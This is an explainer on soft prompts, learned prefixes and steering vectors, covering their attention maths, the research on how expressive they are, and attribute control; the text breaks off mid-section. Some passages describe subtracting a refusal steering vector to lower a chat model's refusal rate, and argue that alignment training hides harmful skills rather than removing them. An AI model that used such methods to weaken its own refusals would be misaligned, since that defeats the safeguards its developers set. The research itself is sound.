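# Soft prompts and learned prefixes for controlling the style, persona and safety behaviour of language models

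## Soft prompts, learned prefixes and steering vectors

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that a developer feeds to a language model in place of written instructions or alongside them. Each vector is a list of up to a few thousand numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the model produces the kind of text the developer wants, while the model itself is frozen, meaning its own weights stay fixed. A learned prefix does the same job with trained vectors in every layer of the model. Soft prompts and learned prefixes are together called continuous prompts, as opposed to text prompts, which consist of ordinary words.

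Developers use continuous prompts for tasks such as summarising news and improving a model's mathematics. The use relevant to style and safety is attribute control, which means making generated text show a chosen property. For example, a shop might want product descriptions with a cheerful tone, and a language school might want a chatbot that stays in the persona of a patient tutor through an hour of conversation. A company that hosts a model might want it to refuse a request for a nerve agent recipe but still help a chemistry student with homework.

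Writing a text prompt is the easiest way to control a model's style, persona or safety behaviour, but *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes prompting as sensitive to phrasing and to the order of examples. Fine-tuning, or retraining the weights, usually works more reliably on the target task, but it takes far more resources and can damage abilities the developer wanted to keep. Continuous prompts and steering vectors both leave the weights unchanged, so a developer can remove either at any time and get the original model back. Steering vectors work by changing the model's intermediate results while it runs.

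### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. The example throughout is gpt-oss-20b, whose dimensions appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, here of 201,088 entries. The model has a table with one row for each entry, and that row is the token's embedding, a vector of 2,880 numbers. A ten-token sentence therefore enters the first layer as ten such vectors. The layers can process vectors that are not rows of the table, and soft prompts make use of this.

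At each token position the embedding starts off a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) writes the attention half of this update, leaving out normalisation, as

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_j h_{ij}(x_i),$$

where $h_{ij}$ is the $j$-th attention head of layer $i$. A feed-forward network then adds a term of its own. gpt-oss-20b has 24 such layers. After the last one, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token appended.

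Attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. Each head multiplies the residual stream at a position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_h})},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j .$$

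Here $d_h$ is the dimension of each query and key vector, and $o_i$ is the head's output. Roughly, a position's key determines how strongly later positions attend to it, and its value determines what information they take from it.

In a left-to-right model, no position receives information from later ones, so a position's keys and values never change once computed. Serving software therefore stores them in a key-value cache and processes only the newest token at each step. The cache is all that the model carries forward from the preceding text, so discarding the text and keeping the cache would not change the continuation.

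### Where a control vector can enter

The input embeddings are the earliest point of entry. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, placed trained vectors there and named the training method prompt tuning. With $m$ trained vectors $p$ and the embeddings $e$ of an $n$-token text, the model's input becomes

$$(p_1,\dots,p_m,\,e_1,\dots,e_n).$$

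The developer only has to store the table of $m$ vectors. The model processes them like any other tokens from the first layer onwards. They usually come first, but *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts them inside the system message, before the user's question.

A learned prefix goes directly into the key-value cache, not the input. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives each prefix position a trained key and value in every layer. These positions have no tokens, and no layer computes anything at them. Later tokens can attend to these extra entries, which shifts each head's output towards the trained values in proportion to the attention the trained keys receive.

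A soft prompt at the very start of the input is a restricted kind of learned prefix. Each layer computes keys and values for the prompt's positions once and caches them, and the prompt affects later tokens only through those cached entries. Zhang and colleagues note that a developer can run this step in advance and serve the result as a key-value prefix. The frozen layers must be able to produce all of these keys and values from one input vector per position, so a freely trained prefix can hold combinations that no soft prompt would yield.

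The equivalence depends on the soft prompt's position and the type of model. If other text comes before the soft prompt, attention mixes information from that text into the prompt's positions, which changes their keys and values. Lester and colleagues used T5 models, whose encoder lets every position attend to every other, so the soft prompt's internal representation also adapts to the input that follows it. They count this as an advantage over prefix tuning, whose trained entries are the same for every input.

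A steering vector is added later, to the residual stream at a chosen layer. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, obtained one from a single pair of text prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They ran the model on each prompt, recorded the residual stream at the input to one layer, and subtracted one recording from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient that sets the strength, and added the result to the stream while the model processed other text. With a wedding vector added at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without the vector.

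One pair makes for a noisy vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and they differ only in the answer letter at the end: one letter stands for the behaviour, say refusing a request, and the other for its opposite. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the mean difference in activations at that letter,

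$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\big[a_L(p,c_+)-a_L(p,c_-)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of questions $p$ with their two answers. Whatever the two runs share, such as the subject of the question, cancels. The method adds $v$, times a positive or negative multiplier, at every position after the user's prompt. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 when left alone, 0.86 with the refusal vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted.

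The best layer for these vectors varies, so the common description of them as belonging in the middle layers is only loosely right. Panickssery and colleagues found the strongest effect around layer 13 of the 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while the wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of the 48 in GPT-2-XL.

The three controls also require different kinds of access to the model. Training a continuous prompt takes gradients, so the developer needs the weights and must be able to run backward as well as forward passes. Computing a steering vector as a difference of activations takes only forward passes, and Panickssery and colleagues could make one in under five minutes on one GPU. Researchers have also found steering vectors by gradient descent, so a steering vector is defined by where it enters the model rather than how it is made. At run time, a soft prompt needs an interface that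 accepts embeddings in place of token numbers, a learned prefix needs write access to the cache, and a steering vector needs a hook into one layer. A customer who can only send text to the model and receive text back cannot use any of them.

### Training on target text

The basic training objective is the one that trains language models in general, with nearly everything held still. Let $\theta$ stand for the frozen weights, $P$ for the soft prompt, $x$ for an input and $y$ for the text that the model ought to produce. Training looks for

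$$P^{\star}=\arg\min_{P}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_{\theta}(y_t\mid P,x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

Training searches for the vectors that make the target text most likely, with each token predicted from the input and the target tokens before it. Zhang and colleagues also divide the sum by the length of $y$ so that long answers do not dominate. For attribute control, the developer chooses targets that show the attribute, such as refusals of harmful requests. Prefix tuning uses the same objective, with the prefix in place of $P$.

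Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained soft prompts to make frozen models score chatbot replies for toxicity, bias and personalisation as human annotators had. The input is a scoring rubric and a piece of dialogue, and the target is the annotators' rounded average score followed by an end marker. In one training step, the software looks up the embeddings of the input, puts 32 trainable vectors in front and runs the whole sequence through the frozen layers. If the target score is 4 and the model gives the digit 4 a probability of 0.02, the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.02$, or about 3.9. The end marker adds its own loss, but the soft prompt and the input add none because the training code masks them out.

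Next comes the backward pass. It works out, for each number in the 32 vectors, how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. To get there the gradient has to travel from the loss back through every frozen layer to the input, and *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which trains soft prompts for vision-language models, points out that this is the longest route a gradient can take. Methods that place small trainable modules in each layer get an update close to the loss, whereas here there is one set of trainable numbers at the far end. A soft prompt therefore saves on what the optimiser must store and update, but the backward pass still crosses the whole model. The optimiser finally moves each number a little against its gradient,

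$$P\leftarrow P-\eta\,\nabla_P\mathcal{L},$$

or some refinement of this rule. If the probability of the digit 4 has now gone up to 0.03, its loss has fallen to about 3.5, and the next example follows.

Janusko and colleagues trained for three epochs on 9,615 examples with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.03. Agreement with the annotators rose in all twelve combinations of model and scoring dimension. The size of the gains should be discounted somewhat, because the untrained Qwen models gave most of their scores at one end of the scale, which is easy to correct, and because the reported figures come from the better of two starting points, chosen on the test set.

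Those starting points were random numbers and the embeddings of a short written instruction. Lester and colleagues had earlier found that the choice matters a lot for small models but stops mattering at 11 billion parameters. They also used a learning rate of 0.3 for the prompt, three hundred times the rate for their full fine-tuning runs. Learned prefixes were more sensitive to the training setup. When Li and Liang optimised the keys and values directly, training was unstable and results dropped slightly, so they trained a smaller matrix together with a feed-forward network that expands it into the prefix. After training, they kept only the network's output.

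### Size and expressive power

The number of values in a soft prompt is its length times the width of the embeddings. Zhang and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with soft prompts of 256 vectors. Each prompt had 256 × 2,880 = 737,280 values, equal to 0.0035% of the model's 20.9 billion parameters.

Each position in a learned prefix needs a key and a value for every key-value head in every layer. gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 8 key-value heads each, and every key or value is 64 numbers long, so one position takes 24 × 2 × 8 × 64 = 24,576 numbers, about eight and a half times as many as a soft prompt vector.

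| Control for gpt-oss-20b | Numbers per position | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, one layer | (one vector for all positions) | 2,880 |
| Soft prompt, 256 vectors | 2,880 | 737,280 |
| Learned prefix, 30 positions | 24,576 | 737,280 |
| Learned prefix, 256 positions | 24,576 | 6,291,456 |

The model's 64 query heads share keys and values in groups of eight; otherwise the prefix would be much larger. Older models lack this sharing, so each prefix position in the far smaller GPT-2 Medium takes twice as many numbers (24 layers × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152). Five positions take 245,760 numbers, which matches the roughly 250,000 that Li and Liang give for one of their tasks.

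The two founding papers differed on whether the extra numbers improve results. Li and Liang tested GPT-2 on turning data tables into sentences and BART, another language model, on summarising news articles. On a set of restaurant descriptions, their prefix scored 69.7 in BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written references, while full fine-tuning scored 68.2. On summaries, the prefix scored somewhat lower than fine-tuning. They also trained vectors at the input alone, which is effectively a soft prompt, and BLEU fell to 62.2 with ten vectors and 61.9 with twenty. They concluded that the embedding layer alone is not expressive enough. But twenty vectors hold 20,480 numbers, a twelfth as many as the prefix, so the comparison changes both how many numbers are trained and where they are placed.

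Lester and colleagues got better results from soft prompts with larger models. They tested T5 models of five sizes on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English comprehension tasks. Soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning on the small models, but the difference shrank as size increased and disappeared at 11 billion parameters, where even a single vector did well. GPT-2 Medium has 345 million parameters, so model size probably explains much of the disagreement, though the tasks differed too. Neither group trained a vector for a sentiment, a persona or a refusal.

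Recent results favour the soft prompt on larger models. Zhang and colleagues studied 23 cases in which reinforcement learning had improved a model's mathematics, coding or work as an agent, using models of 7 to 35 billion parameters. They trained 256 input vectors on the improved model's answers and gave them to the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The vectors recovered at least 90% of the improvement in 22 of the 23 cases. Some of these scores are biased upward because the researchers chose certain checkpoints using the same benchmarks that they report, but the general pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that input vectors have too little influence on a model.

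A control can also have less influence than its count of stored numbers suggests. In gpt-oss-20b, every second layer lets a token attend only to the 128 most recent positions. Once an answer exceeds that length, its new tokens can attend directly to a soft prompt at the start in only 12 of the 24 layers. A learned prefix would face the same limit unless the serving code exempted it. Without that exemption, half of its 6.3 million numbers would go unused for most of a long reply.

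## How a learned prefix changes attention

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) showed that the output of an attention head with a learned prefix splits exactly into the output it would have produced without the prefix and a contribution from attending to the prefix. Much of the later theory of continuous prompts builds on this formula.

### Splitting a head's output in two

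Take one head at one position, with query $q$. The text up to that position supplies keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$, and the prefix supplies $m$ trained keys $\tilde k_r$ and values $\tilde v_r$. Attention exponentiates every score before it normalises, so it helps to name the two totals, $C$ for content and $P$ for prefix:

$$Z_C=\sum_{j}e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad Z_P=\sum_{r=1}^{m}e^{q\cdot\tilde k_r/\sqrt{d_h}} .$$

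Without the prefix, the head's output $o$ is the sum of the content values, each times its exponentiated score, divided by $Z_C$. With the prefix, all entries share one denominator:

$$o'=\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}\,v_j+\sum_r e^{q\cdot\tilde k_r/\sqrt{d_h}}\,\tilde v_r}{Z_C+Z_P}.$$

Now split the fraction at the plus sign, then multiply and divide the content part by $Z_C$ and the prefix part by $Z_P$:

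$$o'=\frac{Z_C}{Z_C+Z_P}\cdot\frac{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}\,v_j}{Z_C}+\frac{Z_P}{Z_C+Z_P}\cdot\frac{\sum_r e^{q\cdot\tilde k_r/\sqrt{d_h}}\,\tilde v_r}{Z_P}.$$

The fraction over $Z_C$ is the original output $o$. The fraction over $Z_P$ is what the head would return if the prefix were the only thing in its context; call it $o_P$. With $\lambda=Z_P/(Z_C+Z_P)$, the line becomes

$$o'=(1-\lambda)\,o+\lambda\,o_P .$$

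The prefix attention share, $\lambda$, is the fraction of this position's attention in this head that goes to the prefix. The derivation is exact and holds for any prefix, trained or random.

Suppose two content tokens have exponentiated scores of 3 and 2, and a prefix of one position has 5/3.

| Entry | Exponentiated score | Weight without prefix | Weight with prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content token 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
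| Content token 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Prefix | 5/3 | – | 0.25 |

Here $\lambda$ is 0.25, so each content weight shrinks to three quarters of its original value, and the ratio between the two tokens' weights stays 3 to 2. The output can still change substantially. If the content values are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the prefix value is $(2,2)$, the output goes from $(0.6,\,0.4)$ to $(0.95,\,0.80)$.

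The prefix's share $\lambda$ varies from position to position because both totals depend on the query. If the content total at another position were 15 and the prefix total were still 5/3, $\lambda$ would be 0.1. The term $o_P$ also depends on the query, which determines how attention divides among the prefix positions, but it does not depend on the other tokens in the context.

For every query, $o_P$ is a weighted average of the same $m$ trained values. A prefix of one position therefore always adds the same vector, in varying amounts, and a prefix of $m$ positions adds vectors from a space of at most $m$ dimensions. An adapter is a small trained network, inserted into a layer, that reduces its input to fewer dimensions and then expands it again. He and colleagues compare prefix length to that reduced number of dimensions. The limit on a prefix's dimensions applies to each head separately.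 Heads in gpt-oss-20b are 64 numbers wide, so 64 prefix positions are enough for the trained values to span every direction in a head.

### Relative attention within one layer

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) concluded from the same algebra that a prefix cannot change the relative attention a head gives to different content tokens. If position $i$ gave content token $j$ the weight $a_{ij}$ without the prefix, it gives it $(1-\lambda_i)\,a_{ij}$ with the prefix, so every content token loses the same proportion. Full fine-tuning can change the relative weights because it changes the matrices that produce queries and keys. At its own layer, a prefix adds only a bias that pushes the output towards the trained values.

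That push may span fewer directions than the rank limit allows. Petrov and colleagues found that in trained prefixes of several positions, the division of attention among those positions hardly varied with the input. When that happens, $o_P$ is nearly constant and a long prefix works much like a short one. They suspect the cause is that each prefix vector must both attract attention through its key and set the direction of the push through its value, and these requirements conflict during training. This explanation assumes that one vector produces both the key and the value, as in their version of the method. Li and Liang trained keys and values separately, which would remove that conflict.

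To test whether the limit matters in practice, Petrov and colleagues built small transformers so that they knew exactly which tasks each model had learned. The first learned to sort ten digits into ascending order. Others were trained on an equal mix of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every element and adding two to every element. The researchers then trained prefixes for tasks the models had already learned and for new ones.

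| Pretrained on | Target task | Prefix length | Accuracy with prefix | Accuracy with trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort, 1 layer | Descending sort | 1 | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks, 1 layer | Any one of the four | 1 | 90–98% | – |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Ascending sort, then add one | 12 | 93% | – |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Double histogram | 12 | 1% | – |
| Four tasks, 4 layers | Double histogram | 12 | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

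The sorting failure follows from the formula. The pretrained head attends first to the smallest digits, but descending order requires it to attend first to the largest, and no prefix can reverse that order in a one-layer model. The double histogram task replaces each element with the number of times it occurs in the list, which requires finding and counting equal elements. None of the four pretraining tasks involves this. LoRA, which adds small trained matrices to frozen weights, learned the double histogram with the same number of trained parameters as the prefix, so a shortage of parameters does not explain the prefix's failure.

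To explain how a prefix can succeed when it supplies only a push, Petrov and colleagues propose that the attention layer computes all four answers in parallel and stores them in different directions of the residual stream. The feed-forward network then picks one, and a constant push along the right direction would determine which one it picks. Their plots support this explanation. Without a prefix, the activations at the last input position show no relation to the task the model is about to perform, but with prefixes they form a separate cluster for each task.

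This is mostly encouraging for attribute control. A large language model has been trained on cheerful and gloomy prose, patient tutors and polite refusals, so a prefix for one of these only has to select what the model has already learned. The implication for safety is less comfortable. Petrov and colleagues infer that if prompts can only elicit existing skills, the success of adversarial prompts against aligned models suggests that alignment training hides harmful skills without removing them. They acknowledge, though, that findings from toy models may not carry over to large ones. A model trained on four tasks has very few skills to combine, whereas one trained on much of the internet may have the components of nearly any behaviour a developer would want.

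### Effects through later layers

The fixed ratios hold only for comparisons at the same layer with the same inputs. Once a prefix has changed the output of the first layer, the second layer computes its queries and keys from changed vectors. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $t_i$ be the original first-layer output at position $i$, $\mu$ the trained value of a one-position prefix, $\lambda_i$ its share at position $i$, and $H$ the matrix that turns two vectors into an attention score. The second-layer score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes, up to scaling,

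$$\lambda_i\lambda_j\,\mu^{\!\top}H\mu+\lambda_j(1-\lambda_i)\,t_i^{\!\top}H\mu+\lambda_i(1-\lambda_j)\,\mu^{\!\top}Ht_j+(1-\lambda_i)(1-\lambda_j)\,t_i^{\!\top}Ht_j .$$

The part with $\mu^{\top}Ht_j$ depends on the content at position $j$, so it can raise the scores of some tokens relative to others. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.25 at every position, and a second-layer head would give two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0.4 without the prefix. Their scores then differ by $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41, and the factor $(1-\lambda)^2$ shrinks the difference to 0.23. If the prefix part adds 1 to the second token's score and nothing to the first's, the weights become 0.32 and 0.68, so a prefix in layer one has changed which token gets more attention in layer two.

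The push makes certain kinds of token attract more attention, or makes certain positions more responsive, but each part it adds to the score depends on the content of only one position. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can change $H$ and so create a new rule for which queries match which keys. The restriction on the push applies only to the simplified two-layer model. With feed-forward networks between the layers, the push can have more complicated effects.

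Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) dispute this account in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*. They trained 32-position prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to label the emotions in Reddit comments. They then removed the prefix columns from the final layer's attention weights, rescaled the rest to sum to one and compared the result with the original model's weights. The patterns over the real tokens had clearly changed. They argue that a fixed attention pattern therefore cannot be why prefixes do badly on modern models.

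Wang and colleagues' observation is compatible with the formula, because the effects of all earlier prefixes have accumulated by the final layer. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the condition precisely. A layer's relative attention is the same as it would be with the same inputs and no prefix, but it matches the original model's pattern only at the lowest layer that has a prefix. (The atlas is a technical report that compares 382 fine-tuning methods as mathematical maps. Its four human authors wrote it with the AI model Claude Opus 5.5.) Consistent with this, Petrov and colleagues had checked the first layer of LLaMA and found the relative weights unchanged. The heat maps of Wang and colleagues, which cover one example from each of two datasets, do not contradict the theorem, but they weaken the case for using it as a complete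 explanation of what deep models can and cannot learn from a prefix.

Wang and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker on this point. They compared hidden representations in layer 18 of the Qwen model with and without a prefix, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical representations. The index fell from 0.88 to 0.82 to 0.80 as the prefix grew from 16 to 32 to 64 positions, while LoRA left it at 0.998. They treat the drop as a proxy for changed attention patterns. But a prefix can also change representations by mixing in its own values while leaving relative attention unchanged, and the index does not distinguish between these two effects.

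### Competition between prefix and text

Wang and colleagues offer a different reason for poor results, which follows from the denominator of $\lambda$. The prefix and the text share one unit of attention, so if one is much longer than the other, it can take most of that attention. In the worked example, the prefix received a quarter of the attention when the text had two tokens. With twenty tokens and the same mix of scores, $Z_C$ would be 50 and the prefix's share would fall to 0.03. A prefix that sets a tutor persona would lose influence in the same way over an hour of conversation, unless its trained keys score high enough to offset the added text.

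Their remedy is to take the prefix out of the shared denominator. PrefixMemory-Tuning leaves the head's output whole and adds a trained term,

$$o'=o+M^{\!\top}\phi(q),$$

where $M$ is a trained matrix and $\phi$ a fixed nonlinear function of the query. The text then keeps all of its attention, and the size of the added term no longer depends on how long the text is.

On three classification tasks with one training example per class, accuracy averaged across LLaMA and Qwen models was 70% for PrefixMemory-Tuning, 62% for LoRA and 41% for ordinary prefix tuning. Ordinary prefix tuning did worst on LLaMA, where it scored 6% on the emotion labels compared with 36% for LoRA. The gap was much smaller on Qwen, at 21% compared with 27%.

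The new method works better in this setting, but it is less clear from these numbers why. The change removes the competition for attention, but it also replaces a list of trained values with a more flexible matrix. For the LLaMA model, that matrix brings the total to 16.9 million trained numbers, compared with at most 8.4 million for the keys and values of 32 prefix positions. Some of the gap may also come from prefixes that never trained properly, since prefixes are known to be sensitive to the training setup and Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate, with no separate value for them.

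One of their measurements does agree with the earlier findings of Petrov and colleagues. They examined how many directions are occupied by the changes each method makes to the attention output in Qwen's last layer. The changes from an ordinary prefix were concentrated in a few directions, while those from PrefixMemory-Tuning spread over many more. Both groups therefore find that trained prefixes use only part of the space their length makes available.

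### What a prompt can express in principle

The toy tasks concern particular frozen models. A separate line of theory considers what a continuous prompt could do if someone could also choose the frozen weights, and in that setting a prompt can do far more.

Petrov and colleagues also proved one of these results. Their example uses a vocabulary of four tokens and a model that reads one prompt token and one user token, then gives a one-token answer. There are $4^4=256$ ways to assign an answer to each possible user token. A text prompt can produce at most four of them, because the prompt token has only four possible values. A single soft prompt vector with four numbers can produce all 256, because each number can encode the answer to one user token. They prove this by constructing a transformer whose weights look up the number for the given user token. This is consistent with the limits above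 because the attention pattern doesn't need to change.

In real models too, one soft vector can produce more distinct outputs than one token can. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens, they got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single soft vector, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and they had not exhausted the possibilities.

They later extended the idea to a universal approximation theorem, which shows that a transformer with suitable frozen weights can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function when only its prefix is changed. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), a theorem of this kind requires a single attention head and a number of layers proportional to the sequence length. The survey overstates the theorem by presenting it as a fact about pretrained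 models in general. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but nobody has shown that training on text produces them.

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) reduces the number of prompt tokens that such constructions need. Its transformer has eight layers with at most eight heads each, and the reduction comes from a special activation function in the first feed-forward network. Mathematicians had designed that function so that a network of fixed size could approximate any continuous function to any accuracy. The theorem therefore applies to a purpose-built architecture that is quite different from the models developers use.

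Hsu and Lai (2026) prove in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that, given the right soft prompt, one layer of softmax attention with random, untrained weights can approximate any function that satisfies a mild smoothness condition on a bounded domain. Their construction relies on the resemblance between attention and the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a statistical method that stores examples of a function and predicts its value at a new point by averaging the stored values, with more weight on nearby examples. The soft prompt vectors serve as the stored examples and the query as the new point. Hsu and Lai find the vectors by solving linear equations that make the attention scores fall off with distance as the estimator requires.

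The prompt must store more examples as the required accuracy increases, and Hsu and Lai derive a trade-off between the prompt's length, the magnitude of its vectors and the width of the network. This setting is very different from that of a developer training 20 or 200 vectors by gradient descent on a pretrained model. Still, the theorem rules out one simple explanation of the failures above, that input vectors are inherently too weak to control a frozen transformer.

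### What a trained predictor will and will not do

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied the more realistic case of a soft prompt applied to trained weights. They trained small transformers to predict coin flips, a task simple enough that the best possible prediction can be calculated. Every training sequence came from a new coin whose probability of heads was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so the network had to estimate the bias from the flips it had seen. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the optimal rule is to predict heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$, and the trained networks come close to it.

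They then froze the network and trained a six-position prefix for a single coin with a bias of 0.2. The optimal predictor for that coin predicts 0.2 every time, whatever the flips. A prefix of six ordinary flips cannot produce this predictor. One head and five tails give a prediction of 0.25, six tails give 0.125, and in both cases the network keeps adjusting its prediction to later flips. A soft prompt of six vectors reached the optimum. It was trained on sequences of 50 flips and lost only a little accuracy at 200.

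The next target was a mixture: each sequence came from a coin whose probability of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal chance. After six heads in ten flips, the optimal predictor for this mixture puts most of its weight on the 0.8 coin and gives heads a probability of 0.76. The rule learned in training gives 0.58. No prefix achieved optimal prediction. Soft prompts helped somewhat but fell short even with 25 vectors, whereas LoRA and full fine-tuning both succeeded.

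Genewein and colleagues explain the difference in Bayesian terms. The trained network behaves as if it began with a uniform belief over biases and updated it with each flip. Any sequence of real flips turns that belief into a distribution with a single peak. More flips make the peak narrower, as the single coin requires, but the mixture requires two peaks, which no sequence of flips can produce. This argument covers only prompts made of real tokens. It doesn't apply to soft prompts, because their vectors differ from anything the network was trained on, but experiments found that they had the same limitation.

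Oddly, soft prompts came quite close to optimal prediction on the same two-coin mixture in an untrained transformer with random weights, although performance fell off quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. This fits Hsu and Lai's theorem and suggests that the barrier in the pretrained network comes partly from what the network has learned, not only from any general weakness of soft prompts.

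By this account, a continuous prompt works best when its target is something the model already adapts to from context. A single tone or persona that is common in the training text looks more like the single coin. It is hard to judge how far the analogy holds, because nobody can write down the mixture of tasks a large language model was trained on.

### Soft prompts as prefixes, and the missing neutral setting

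The results on prefixes also apply to soft prompts at the start of the input, because in a left-to-right model a soft prompt affects later tokens only through its cached keys and values. Petrov and colleagues described how to copy those keys and values into a prefix. Li and colleagues later proved, layer by layer, that the model then processes the text just as it would with the soft prompt, and they stated the conditions under which this holds.

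The easiest condition to miss is that the position numbers must match. After a soft prompt of 20 vectors, the first word of the text is at position 20. Many models encode positions by rotating queries and keys, so if the prefix software starts the text at position 0 instead, the distances between the text and the prefix are wrong. In a three-layer test model, Li and colleagues found that the two versions were equal to within rounding error when the numbering matched and differed by 1.3 when it did not. Rotating the copied keys back by the length of the prompt restored the match.

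Li and Liang assert that some prefixes do things no soft prompt can imitate, and so do Petrov and colleagues. But Li and colleagues could prove this only for an example with one layer and one token, and they leave the general case open.

They also proved that any prefix changes a single attention head's output on at least one input. A context of one token, $x$, is enough to show this. Without a prefix, the head gives that token all its attention and returns the token's value. With a prefix, $\lambda$ is always greater than zero, so the output stays the same only if $o_P$ equals that value. But $o_P$ is an average of fixed trained values and cannot leave the region between them, while the token's value grows without limit as $x$ is scaled up, so the two must eventually differ. The only exception is a head whose output doesn't depend on the content of its tokens.

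The result is milder in practice. Real transformers normalise the vectors that enter each layer, so $x$ cannot grow without limit, and a prefix can come close to neutral wherever its keys score far below those of the text. The theorem also covers only a single ordinary softmax head, so it does not rule out changes that cancel across several heads. gpt-oss-20b does not meet the theorem's assumptions, because each of its heads has an extra learned term in the softmax denominator.

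Still, a developer who adds a prefix usually starts training from a model that the prefix has already disturbed. LoRA can start from an added matrix of zeros, and a steering vector has a coefficient that goes smoothly down to zero. A one-position prefix resembles a steering vector in adding a fixed direction, though an exact match requires further conditions, but it comes with no such dial. LLaMA-Adapter, a variant covered in the atlas, supplies one. It normalises the attention to the prefix separately and multiplies the result by a trained gate $g$,

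$$o'=o+\tanh(g)\,o_P .$$

At $g=0$ this is exactly the original head, and as in PrefixMemory-Tuning, the text keeps all of its attention.

For a single head, fine-tuning and prefixes can each do something the other cannot, which qualifies the claim of Petrov and colleagues that fine-tuning is strictly more powerful. When the context is a single token, a head without a prefix computes a linear function of that token plus a constant, whatever its weights. Adding almost any prefix makes the function nonlinear, because $\lambda$ varies with the token, and retraining the head's weights cannot reproduce this. Fine-tuning can, however, reverse the head's preference between two content tokens, which no prefix can do. For a whole network, Li and colleagues list as an open problem whether a prefix could be absorbed into the weights.

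## Training prefixes to control sentiment, topic and toxicity

The first tests of learned prefixes for attribute control covered sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), topic and toxicity. Most of this work dates from 2021 to 2023 and used GPT-2 Medium, which continues a text but was never trained to follow instructions. The scores are now out of date, but the problems the work exposed in the training data and scoring do not depend on model size.

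The simplest way to make a positive-sentiment prefix is to train it to make positive texts likely. The texts usually come from IMDb, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. The developer trains one prefix on the positive reviews and another on the negative ones, using the standard prefix-tuning loss, $\mathcal{L}_{LM}=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},H_y)$, where $x$ is a review and $H_y$ is the prefix for attribute $y$.

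To use the result, the developer loads one prefix into the cache, supplies an opening such as "The potato" and lets the model continue.

This loss measures only how predictable the prefix makes the reviews. "Delightful" is more common in positive reviews than in ordinary web text, but so are "film", "plot" and "I". A prefix that raises the probability of all these words gets a lower loss than one that raises only the positive ones, because the objective does not distinguish the sentiment the developer wanted from the other features of reviews.

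Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, call the unwanted features implicit attributes. They ran a topic classifier over the training data, and it labelled up to 98% of the IMDb film reviews as science and technology. This is probably because the classifier comes from AG News, a collection of news stories sorted into world, sport, business, and science and technology, with no category for film. The label still serves as a rough marker of text that resembles a film review. With an ordinary sentiment prefix, GPT-2 Medium's output scored 91% on this marker and only 72% on the requested sentiment. Asked for a positive continuation of "The last time", the model produced a reminiscence about seeing a film as a child.

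### How attribute control is scored

A control method has to produce the attribute without spoiling the text, so most studies report at least two numbers. The first is attribute accuracy, the share of outputs to which a separate classifier gives the requested label. For toxicity, the usual scorer is Google's Perspective API. The second is perplexity, which stands in for fluency:

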